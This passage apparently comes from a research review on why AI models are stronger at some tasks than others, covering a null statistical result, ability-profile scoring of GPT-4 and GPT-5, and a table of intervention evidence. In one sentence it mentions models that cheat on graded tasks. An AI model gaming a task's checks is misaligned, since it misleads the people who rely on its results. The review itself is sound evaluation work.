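The results were mostly null. The three properties the researcher had named in advance as most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Only one other property had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures. Models did slightly better than expected on tasks that an agent could solve by combining methods it already knew.

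The researcher still believes that models are much better at some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons the analysis might have missed this pattern. The AI's ratings may be wrong, and a yes-or-no answer loses a lot of detail. Models that cheat score zero even on tasks they could have done honestly. The human times are imperfect, and the properties overlap in complicated ways.

The most convincing of these reasons is that the tasks are too alike. Nearly all are software tasks that a program can grade, so any effect of easy checking would be hard to detect among them. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the learning-signal explanation.

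Even a clear pattern would not have separated the causes. The researcher guesses that models do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve step by step. The first suggests that the cause is data and the second that it is signal, but developers prefer to train on tasks that are easy to score, so the same tasks usually have both. METR had this problem when agents did better on its MirrorCode tasks than on its main suite. METR suggested that MirrorCode's precise specifications had helped, that companies were already training on similar tasks, or both.

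### Ability profiles

Another approach is to test a model's abilities separately and see which are weakest. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten broad abilities from a well-established theory of human intelligence and makes each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 4 points for visual processing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from one session to the next.

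The zero score for memory storage fits the memory explanation, but it doesn't show that a lack of memory causes any particular gap. The total score more than doubled while storage stayed at zero, and models have since caught up on ARC-AGI-3 with weights that stay fixed during use. A missing ability limits a model only on tasks that need that ability and have no substitute for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions". Their main example is a huge context window used in place of lasting memory, which they consider expensive and unsuited to work that builds up over weeks. They are right that a workaround can hide a weakness until the job gets longer, but the weakness may never matter on short jobs.

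They also acknowledge that the total can mislead, because a model with 90 points and no memory would still be badly impaired. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally and to testing each only once, since a skill that disappears the next day shouldn't count for much. He would rather weaken or strengthen one ability at a time and measure what happens to the others, which is again a test by intervention. Until someone can do that, he suggests weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people.

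His example shows that this is a poor substitute. He complains that equal weights overrate a model that can't remember, but his own illustrative weights reduce memory storage from 10% of the total to 7%. They raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates both models and tasks on 18 abilities. Comparing a model's profile with a new task's helps predict whether the model will succeed and suggests why. The suggested explanation is still based on correlation, because a task that needs a lot of memory is often also long and hard to check. Profiles are most useful for deciding which intervention to try first.

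### The best evidence for each kind of work

Few of the studies below were designed to separate the causes, so the ratings are rough. "Strong" means a large effect on one model with little else changed.

| Kind of work | Best intervention evidence | What it points to | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | Staged requests with failure reports raised completion from 40% to 64% in Feng and colleagues' test | Feedback during the job, more than missing information | Moderate, because agents also had more turns |
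| Commissioned projects | No experiment that changes one cause alone | Nothing yet | None |
| Desktop software | Recipes and a command line raised success on Mac tasks from 39% to 74% | Missing know-how | Weak to moderate, because the tools changed too |
| Novel visual puzzles | A harness that kept Astra's reasoning raised its score from 63% to nearly 100% | Context lost by the test's harness | Strong, though two features changed together |
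| Research judgment | Training on past outcomes made a model better than experts at predicting results | Missing learning signal | Moderate, and only for this part of taste |
| Literary writing | Fine-tuning on an author's books reversed trained readers' preference | Data or signal, rather than a basic limit | Strong for short passages, none for novels |
| Error checking | Splitting up papers and using more computing power raised the share of errors found from 55% to 90% | Harness and budget | Weak, with 29 errors and no count of false alarms |
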